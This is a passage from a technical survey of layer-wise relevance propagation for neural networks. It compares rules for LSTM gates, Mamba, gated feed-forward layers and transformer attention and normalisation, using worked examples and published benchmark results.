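Neuron $k$ receives relevance in proportion to the leading term, and each neighbour in proportion to its own term in the sum. With one neighbour, both activations equal to 1, $b = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the output is 0.5 and the terms are 0.667 and −0.25. Rescaling the terms to sum to the output gives 0.8 and −0.3. Setting the neighbour's activation to zero would raise the output by only 0.167, so the rule gives the correct sign but overstates the suppression by a factor of almost two.

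To test the rule, Binder and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Taylor-based rule reduced it from 37.10 to 35.47 with the epsilon-rule in the other layers, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the alpha-beta rule. For ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scenes, the paper reports only the change relative to bypassing the layer, over 5,000 images each:

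| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| Epsilon-rule, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 8.47 | 5.34 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.29 | −0.39 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1.98 | −1.06 |

The Taylor-based rule helped a lot with the two smaller values of $\varepsilon$, which also gave the best heatmaps overall. (Another table in the paper implies that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gained more than $\varepsilon = 1$, so the two rows may be swapped.) With the alpha-beta rule it made almost no difference on these two collections. Montavon and colleagues bypassed the same kind of layer in CaffeNet and GoogLeNet while using z-plus, so doing so probably had little effect on their results.

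### The LSTM and the rule that ignores gates

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory, the cell state $c_t$, from each step to the next. It computes its gates and its new signal from the current input $x_t$ and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate} \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate} \\
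o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate} \\
s_t &= \tanh(W_s x_t + U_s h_{t-1} + b_s) && \text{signal} \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot s_t && \text{cell state} \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. Every step contains three such products, and one factor in each is a gate between 0 and 1.

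In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above. They intended the rule for the GRU as well, a related recurrent network in which a gate can also be 1 minus a sigmoid, but tested it only on an LSTM.

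An LSTM's cell state is the sum of $f_t c_{t-1}$ and $i_t s_t$, so LRP divides its relevance between these terms in proportion to their values. An earlier step's share includes the product of all later forget gates as a factor. If these gates are all 0.9, a signal from 20 steps ago contributes 12% of what it would without forgetting.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) adds a justification from deep Taylor decomposition. The paper models the relevance of the product as a constant times $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal. The sigmoid is never zero, so the product is zero only where $z_s$ is zero. The nearest root therefore leaves $z_g$ unchanged, and the gate's term in the Taylor expansion is zero.

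The signal's term has the same error as the first-order term for a single tanh neuron. With a gate of 0.5 and $z_s = 2$, the product is 0.482, but the first-order term is 1. The expansion would be exact if the signal used ReLU or no activation function. So the argument explains why the gate gets no relevance, but it doesn't derive how much the signal gets.

### Tests on film reviews and arithmetic

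The 2017 paper tested the rule on an LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Deleting words in order of relevance changed the accuracy more than deleting them in order of their squared derivatives. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared more methods on the same network. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. They started with the most relevant words in correctly classified sentences, to lower the accuracy, and with the least relevant words in misclassified sentences, to raise it.

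Arras and colleagues also built arithmetic tasks with a known right answer. Each sequence contains random numbers, two of them in a separate input channel, and the network must add those two or subtract the second from the first. An LSTM with a single memory cell and 17 parameters can learn this, and they trained 50 such networks per task. The relevance of each of these two numbers should rise and fall with its value, and all other numbers should receive none.

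The table gives the results for word removal and for subtraction. In the word-removal columns, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words chosen by how much their absence changes the predicted probability. For subtraction, the ideal correlations are 1 for the first number and −1 for the second.

| Method | Most relevant words removed | Least relevant words removed | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
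|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 96 | 50 | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Occlusion sets one input to zero and records the change in the score. Contextual decomposition was designed for LSTMs. Both methods did well on addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Occlusion failed on subtraction, probably because the network never saw a sequence with only one marked number during training.

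The all-to-the-signal rule clearly beats the other LRP rules. Its lead over gradient × input comes only from the sentiment test. Gradient × input does well on arithmetic even though it can count a product twice, perhaps because the gates in these small networks stay close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so the gates receive hardly any gradient.

The half-each rule scored no better than chance on the film reviews, but this may be due to the gate's sigmoid rather than the split. Relevance that reaches a gate must pass through a sigmoid neuron, where LRP-0 can produce values that are far too large and have the wrong sign. Giving the gate no relevance avoids this problem. Arras and colleagues did not test the half-each rule with a repaired sigmoid, so we can't tell from their results whether the split or the sigmoid caused the low score.

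### When the gate carries the decision

The arithmetic tasks suit the all-to-the-signal rule because the numbers reach the memory cell as signals. Arras and colleagues removed the explicit markers used in earlier versions of the task because there was no known correct relevance for a marker. They also report that the rule performed worse in networks with more memory cells, and suspect that larger networks store some of the numbers in their gates.

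*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* describes a case in which the all-to-the-signal rule misses an essential event. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, but coins count only after it has picked up a moneybag. A network learned to predict the final reward from the agent's moves by storing the moneybag in memory and using it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The all-to-the-signal rule gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, without which the reward would have been zero. The half-each and proportional rules both gave relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it.

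This network was a modified LSTM without forget or output gates and with a sigmoid in place of tanh for the signal. The Taylor argument for ignoring the gate doesn't apply to it, because a product of two sigmoids has no root. The evidence is also limited to individual example sequences. But the mechanism is simple enough to occur in an ordinary LSTM. The forward-pass argument doesn't rule this out, because although a gate's value scales the relevance of the signal, the inputs that opened the gate still receive no relevance for opening it.

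In language, the rule doesn't always miss such modifiers. Across 213 two-word phrases such as "not good", explained for the class "negative", the negation received an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4, so the negation must have influenced the score partly through signals. But when a word receives no relevance, a user can't tell whether it was unimportant or acted only through gates.

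### Where Mamba loses conservation

Mamba is a sequence model whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a transformer's grows with its square. Like an LSTM, it updates a state at every step:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

In older state-space models, $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are fixed. Mamba computes them from the input, so what it keeps in memory can depend on the input. Each block then multiplies the result by a gate, which is a linear function of the block's input passed through SiLU.

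Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient × input and looked for the places where relevance fails to add up. They found three and repaired each one:

- SiLU, where they apply the identity rule.
- The state update, where the derivative also counts the input's influence on $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$. They hold these parameters constant, which leaves a linear system.
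- The product with the gate, where relevance doubles. They give half to each factor.

The doubling follows from the scaling argument used for ReLU networks. After the other two repairs, both factors are linear in the input if one ignores biases, so multiplying the input by $t$ multiplies their product by $t^2$. Differentiating $y(tx) = t^2 y(x)$ with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = 2y$$

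Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area between two curves, one for deleting the least relevant inputs first and one for deleting the most relevant first. Their method scored 4.715 on ImageNet with a vision version of Mamba. The best earlier method, which treats Mamba as a form of attention, scored 2.676, and gradient × input scored −0.018, about the same as a random order. For a language model with 2.8 billion parameters that classifies medical biographies, the corresponding scores were 7.083, 5.326 and −1.434.

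They also removed the repairs one at a time. The film-review column is for the smallest language model, with 130 million parameters.

| Version | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair, so relevance doubles | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held constant, all relevance to the signal | 1.577 | 3.592 |
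| Without the state-update repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Nearly all the gain comes from holding the state parameters constant. Surprisingly, holding the gate constant conserves relevance but did worse than leaving the doubling in place. Here, keeping the information that flows through the gate mattered more than conserving relevance.

This is the opposite of the LSTM result, where ignoring the gates was the best rule and splitting relevance equally between gate and signal was useless. The activation function is a plausible reason. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, which outputs zero when its input is zero, so relevance can pass through it without the extreme values that sigmoid causes. SiLU's output can also be negative or much larger than 1, which makes the gate more like a second signal than a control on how much of the first gets through. The networks and tests differ in other ways too, so this explanation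 is a guess.

The choice of rule for the linear layers mattered much less. LRP-0 throughout the vision model scored 4.684. Using a gamma-rule in the convolutional layers raised this to 4.715, and using it in every linear layer as well lowered it to 4.196.

### Half each in current language models

The feed-forward layers of many current language models contain a similar product, known as SwiGLU:

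$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x$$

Under the identity rule, SiLU multiplies its input by a constant, and the layer becomes a product of two linear functions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) derives the half-each rule from this. Without that rule, each such layer would double the relevance passing through it, so a path through ten of them would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024. Skip connections let some paths bypass some of these layers, so the error would distort the comparison between inputs as well as the total.

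The LSTM argument for ignoring the gate doesn't apply to SwiGLU. It requires a gate that is never zero, but SiLU is zero when its input is zero, so either factor can make the product zero.

There is little direct evidence on how much the half-each rule helps in these models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it in activation-patching experiments on Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gated layers. For feed-forward outputs, the correlation with the real effects rose from 0.717 with gradients to 0.981 with LRP in the smaller Qwen2 model, but only from 0.471 to 0.622 in the larger one. Pythia-410M, which has no gated layers, improved from 0.501 to 0.948 without the rule. Other repairs must therefore account for much of the improvement, and the experiments don't isolate the rule's contribution. The Mamba comparison above is better evidence, though for a different architecture.

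### Relevance for the selection parameters

Holding $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ constant applies the all-to-the-signal rule to Mamba. An input that makes Mamba remember or forget something else receives no relevance for that effect, just as the moneybag received none. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares explanations of image models with human gaze, also holds these parameters constant, so relevance flows only along the path of the values.

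*MambaLIFT* gives these parameters a share. It explains the difference between the score for an image and the score for a reference image, and divides every product accordingly. If the factors $a$ and $b$ change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from their reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$, their relevances are

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2} \Delta a \Delta b$$

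If the signal rises from 1 to 3 and the gate from 0.4 to 0.5, their product rises by 1.1, of which the signal receives 0.9 and the gate 0.2. If the gate had not changed, the signal would receive everything, and if both reference values were zero, each factor would receive half. The formula therefore includes both simpler rules as special cases, and the reference image determines which one applies. The term that writes new input into Mamba's state has three factors, and each receives a third of the part of the product's change that depends on all three changing together.

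MambaLIFT scored significantly higher than MambaLRP on two sizes of VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions, when deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour. The advantage disappeared when they were replaced with a blurred copy of the picture. Changing how MambaLIFT divides the products altered its heatmaps. But unlike MambaLRP, it also averages its heatmaps over four reference images of random noise, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from giving the selection parameters a share.

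## Transformers: softmax attention and layer normalisation

A transformer computes its attention weights from the input and then multiplies other signals by them, as Mamba does with its state parameters. An LRP method can either hold these weights constant or propagate relevance through them, and the two main LRP methods for transformers differ on this choice. Both hold one factor constant in layer normalisation, which has brought larger gains than the treatment of attention.

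### What the two layers compute

A transformer represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or an image patch) as a vector. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $j$ with the key of every token $i$, converts the results into weights, and averages the values:

$$\ell_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ji} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{\ell_{ji'}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\, v_i$$

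Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The $\ell_{ji}$ are the attention logits, which softmax turns into positive weights $A_{ji}$ that sum to 1 for each query.

Layer normalisation works on one token's vector at a time. It subtracts the mean $m$ of the components and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + \eta}}$$

The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. LRP treats the learned scale and shift that follow as an ordinary linear step. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the components.

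### Why normalisation cancels relevance

Doubling the input of a normalisation layer doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same apart from the effect of $\eta$. If the input $x$ affects the score only through this layer, then $f(tx) = f(x)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

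For a ReLU network without biases, the same calculation gives $f(x)$. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) include the constant $\eta$ and find that a fraction $\eta/(s^2 + \eta)$ of the relevance remains. With a variance $s^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 10^{-6}$, that is about one millionth.

Suppose RMSNorm receives the vector (3, 4). The root mean square is 3.54, so the outputs are 0.849 and 1.131. Let the score be the first output.

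| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Effect of removal | 0.849 | −0.566 | – |

Gradient × input correctly shows that the second input suppresses the first, which is hidden when the divisor is treated as constant. But text heatmaps usually sum the relevance of each token's vector components, and here the components cancel. BERT normalises each token's vector before the first attention layer, so gradient × input on the vectors before that step gives practically zero for every token, however important. In models where a skip connection bypasses the normalisation layer, the tokens keep some relevance, but the total need not match the model's score.

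### Why attention changes the total

Doubling the input of an attention layer doubles the values but quadruples the logits, because each logit is a product of a query and a key. The attention weights then shift towards the tokens with the largest logits, so the output does not scale in any simple way.

Ali and colleagues calculate how far gradient × input departs from conservation. In the notation above, and without biases,

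$$\sum R_{\text{inputs}} = \sum_j R_{o_j} + 2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(\ell, v) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_j}$$

The covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. For a given component of the value vectors, it is positive if tokens with larger logits also have larger values in that component. The factor of 2 appears because gradient × input attributes each logit in full to both the query and the key.

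Ali and colleagues tested this on two trained models, one that classified film reviews and one that classified handwritten digits converted into graphs. They plotted the sum of each heatmap against the model's score. For the digits, the gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the score. With the rules described next, the sums followed the score closely, and they suspect that biases in the linear layers caused the remaining differences.

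### Holding the weights and the divisor fixed

Their repair treats two quantities as constants during the backward pass, the attention weights $A_{ji}$ and the divisor in layer normalisation. Both layers then become linear, and LRP-0 applies to them. For attention, each component of the output divides its relevance among the values:

$$R_{v_i} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\, v_i}{\sum_{i'} A_{ji'}\, v_{i'}}\, R_{o_j}$$

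Queries and keys receive nothing. This is the all-to-the-signal rule from LSTMs, which Ali and colleagues cite as a precedent. The Taylor argument for that rule required a gate that is never zero, and softmax weights meet this condition. For layer normalisation, only the subtraction of the mean remains to be explained:

$$R_{x_i} = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - 1/N)}\, R_{y_j}$$

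Here $N$ is the number of components in the average, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. A programmer does not need to implement either formula, since marking the two quantities as constants and computing gradient × input gives the same result.

Ali and colleagues tested the two repairs separately and together on nine datasets. They started with an empty input, added the tokens or graph nodes from most to least relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. The table shows the results for four of the datasets.

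| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | BACE molecules | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.516 |
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Fixed attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.675 |
| Fixed normalisation only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement in the original paper's tests comes from the method's treatment of normalisation, although the method is best known for its treatment of attention. Holding the normalisation divisor constant improved the results on all nine datasets, whereas holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowered them on two. Once the divisor was held constant, also holding the attention weights constant never added more than 0.015.

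### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that fixed attention weights leave part of the prediction unexplained. If a model answers correctly because a query found the right key, neither the query nor the key receives relevance for it. Their method, AttnLRP, divides each product of a weight and a value equally between the two factors:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\, o_{jp}}\, R_{o_{jp}}, \qquad R_{v_{ip}} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_{ip}}{2\, o_{jp}}\, R_{o_{jp}}$$

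The index $p$ runs over the components of the value vectors, and an implementation adds the usual small stabiliser to the denominators. The weights' relevance then passes through the softmax:

$$R_{\ell_{ji}} = \ell_{ji} \Big( R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}} \Big)$$

Finally, each logit divides its relevance equally between the query and the key.

The softmax rule applies gradient × input to the softmax step alone and does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because a softmax over $N$ logits that are all zero still outputs $1/N$ for each. The logits therefore can't explain the whole output, and the remaining relevance goes to a bias term.

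Requiring the logits to account for all of the relevance causes the same problem as with sigmoid. A logit of zero can have a substantial attention weight, and the next propagation step divides any relevance it receives by nearly zero. In an example about climbing Mount Everest, two older methods of conserving relevance in the softmax produced values with magnitudes around $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP and fixed attention produced values between −4 and 4.

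For normalisation, AttnLRP still treats the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around a vector of zeros, where each output depends only on its own input. The expansion shows which input should receive the relevance, but not how much. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so for a vector with a root mean square of 1, the first-order term is about a thousand times the output. The rule gives sensible amounts only because it rescales the result to conserve relevance.

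### Two tokens, different answers

Suppose a query of 1 attends to two tokens with keys 0 and 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and values 4 and 0. With $d = 1$, the logits equal the keys, the attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 1. The second token's value adds nothing to the output, but its key reduces the first token's attention weight.

| | First token | Second token | Query | Absorbed by the softmax |
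|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | −0.824 | −0.824 | – |
| Fixed attention | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| AttnLRP | 0.5 | −0.206 | −0.206 | 0.912 |
| Effect of removal | 1 | −3 | – | – |

AttnLRP assigns half the output's relevance to the first token's value and half to its attention weight. The softmax rule then assigns the second logit $1.10 \times (0 - 0.75 \times 0.5) = -0.412$, and its key and the query each receive half of this. The first logit is zero, so it receives no relevance.

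With fixed attention, the second token looks irrelevant, although removing it would raise the output from 1 to 4. AttnLRP gives it the correct sign but far too small a magnitude. Gradient × input also gets both signs right, but its relevances sum to −0.648 instead of the output of 1.

AttnLRP's advantage in this example depends on the logits' values. If both keys were lower by 1.10, the logits would be −1.10 and 0. The weights, the output and the effects of removing each token would stay the same, but the second token would receive no relevance and the first would receive 0.294. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while AttnLRP's rule multiplies by each logit's value. Fixed attention gives relevances of 1 and 0 in both cases.

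### AttnLRP's own comparisons

Achtibat and colleagues compared their method with other methods on five combinations of model and data. In the first three columns, the score is the area between two curves, one for deleting the least relevant parts first and the other for deleting the most relevant parts first. In the last two, it is the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lay inside the marked answer.

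| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fixed attention, epsilon-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
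| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, though it tied for first in the last. But on the vision transformer, most of its lead came from the tuned gamma-rule in the linear layers. Fixed attention scored 6.06 with that rule, and propagating relevance through the softmax added only 0.13.

The results for LLaMA 2 are better evidence for AttnLRP, because both LRP methods used the epsilon-rule in the linear layers. The largest gap, 46 percentage points on Mixtral, is harder to interpret because it does not isolate the effect of attention. Mixtral sends each token to a few of several feed-forward networks, or experts, and weights their outputs with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these expert layers and their gated products. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention layers, the gap was three points.

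Finding the most relevant token is also easier than identifying the whole answer. On Mixtral, the overlap between positive relevance and the marked answer was 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.83 for AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes a single token and records the change in the score. It needs a separate run of the model for every token, so a fast method that predicted the results would be useful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, whose authors had proposed neither LRP method, measured how well each one predicts leave-one-out results on BERT. The test data were sentences from film reviews (SST) and complete reviews (IMDB). The deletion gap in the table is the difference between deleting the least relevant words first and deleting the most relevant words first.

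| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, fixed attention agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP did slightly better in the deletion test. On complete reviews, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out were practically equal, and fixed attention did better in the deletion test. This conflicts with Achtibat and colleagues' result for film reviews, where AttnLRP was clearly ahead. The models and details of the tests differ, so neither ranking necessarily holds for a new model.

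The bottom row is also a reason to doubt leave-one-out as a standard for long texts. On complete reviews, the leave-one-out ranking produced less than half the deletion gap of either LRP method, probably because of repetition. If a review calls a film dull in three places, removing one mention changes little, so leave-one-out rates all three as unimportant. Deleting many words together shows their joint effect.

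The study attributes AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax rule, for two reasons. Softmax spreads attention evenly when the logits carry no information, and the rule may treat this default as evidence. The slope of softmax at the actual logits can also poorly predict the large change caused by removing a token. In the study, switching individual BERT layers from AttnLRP to fixed attention improved agreement most in the middle and later layers.

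This is suggestive, but switching a layer both stops relevance from passing through the softmax and gives the values all the relevance instead of half. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding the softmax rule. The correlations are also uncertain, though less so, because the study rescaled each heatmap to sum to 1 before comparing them. If it did this by dividing each heatmap by its total, every sign in a heatmap with a negative total would be reversed.

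### Explanations that depend on brackets

The same study found a separate problem with dividing products equally, which is that the relevances depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. Multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero would lower the result by 24.

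To test this on a trained model, the study built two attention networks without softmax for small MNIST images. They had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither usefully predicted the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, which shows that a method can be consistent between equivalent programs and still be inaccurate.

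A programmer can't regroup the two products this way in an ordinary transformer, because the softmax stands between them. The demonstration still shows that an equal split depends on more than the function itself. Fixed attention avoids this split but still requires a choice of which factor to hold constant.

### Relevance for position

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers add information about position. Some add a learned vector to each token's input embedding. Many recent language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to these encodings.

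For a learned positional encoding, the fix is to apply the epsilon-rule to the sum of the word and position embeddings. If one component of the word embedding is 2 and the position adds 1, a relevance of 3 divides into 2 for the word and 1 for its position. A heatmap that shows only the word's share leaves out the position's share. Stopping the backward pass at the sum of the two vectors, as Ali and colleagues did, easily avoids this loss without a new rule.

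Rotary encodings act inside every attention layer, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP, which sends relevance to queries and keys. They treat each rotation as a second factor in a product and give it half:

$$R_{\text{position},\,i} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{q}_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{k}_i}$$

Here $\tilde{q}_i$ and $\tilde{k}_i$ are the rotated query and key of token $i$. The final heatmap is the sum of the positive values from all layers and the positive relevance of the embeddings.

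The formula assigns position half the relevance that reached the token's query and key, whether the rotation changed the attention weights a lot or hardly at all. A heatmap of this positional relevance may be useful, but it does not isolate the influence of word order.

Bakish and colleagues tested the method on a LLaMA 2-7B model trained to classify film reviews. They either built up the text starting with the most relevant tokens or removed tokens starting with the least relevant. Better relevance scores give a higher probability of the correct class and a lower squared error of the output.

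| Method | Adding tokens, probability | Adding tokens, error | Removing tokens, probability | Removing tokens, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Combined | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Combined, without separate positive sums per layer | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP on all four measures, but without the separate sums of positive values (last row), it does worse on three of them. Much of the gain therefore depends on discarding negative values layer by layer, and a fair comparison would do the same with AttnLRP's relevances for queries and keys. Discarding negative values also prevents the heatmap from showing evidence against a prediction.

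The improvements were smaller for LLaMA 3-8B predicting the next word, where the probability measure rose from 0.559 to 0.562 in the test that adds tokens. On DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the results depended on the order of deletion. For the smallest model, accuracy held up better when the least relevant patches were deleted first, with the area rising from 43.8 to 50.1. When the most relevant patches were deleted first, AttnLRP did better, with an area of 2.80 compared with 3.58, where lower is better. AttnLRP was also ahead in half of all the most-relevant-first comparisons. The results, which come from the authors' own tests, are consistent with a method that covers whole objects more evenly but is less precise about the few most important patches.

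### Locating components inside a language model

LRP can be used for more than input heatmaps, because the backward pass also assigns relevance to every neuron along the way. Achtibat and colleagues applied this to Phi-1.5, a small language model, which had completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron in the middle of the model that responds to texts about cold. When they disabled it and strongly activated another neuron, associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the neurons influence the output, but one example is not enough to establish how reliably relevance identifies such neurons.

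The activation-patching experiments by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues test this more systematically. Patching takes a separate run of the model for each component. A faster estimate multiplies the change in a component's activity between the two prompts by the derivative of the output. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the derivative with LRP's factor $c = R/a$:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot c$$

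In each prompt, one person gave an object to another, and the models had to name the recipient. The table shows the correlation with the true patching effects, first for the derivative and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum that skip connections carry through the model.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.979 / 0.962 |
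| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.461 / 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.942 / 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 / 0.549 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

RelP improved the estimates for the residual stream in all eight models tested. For attention outputs, the derivative was often already accurate, and on GPT-2 Small it was slightly better than RelP. The estimates were least accurate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so it is unclear how well RelP would work on much larger models.

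The paper lists the fixed-attention rule among those available for transformers, but according to its appendix, none of the experiments used it, and derivatives passed through the attention weights as usual. The improvement must come from the other changes: the constant divisor in normalisation, the identity rule for activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, the equal split for gated products. The experiments are therefore further evidence for fixing normalisation, but they do not show how to treat attention.

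In another experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched for the features Pythia-70M uses to make a verb agree with its subject. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. RelP found sets of features about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten calculation steps per estimate.

### A rule for every basic operation

So far, someone has had to decide how LRP should treat the layers of each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their software, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep-learning libraries already keep for computing derivatives.

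That record lacks some values LRP needs. The derivative of a sum is 1 whatever its inputs are, so the library does not store the inputs, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues down the network until it reaches operations whose values are available. It uses those values to recompute the missing inputs, then completes the postponed steps, which Lee and Millan Arias call promises.

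Across 15 models for images, text and audio, including Mamba, the rules covered 31,440 of 31,465 recorded operations. This measures whether the software can run, not whether its heatmaps are right. For example, Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance in an addition according to the absolute size of the inputs, so an input that lowered the sum can appear to have raised it. Chefer and colleagues' correction for skip connections has the same drawback.

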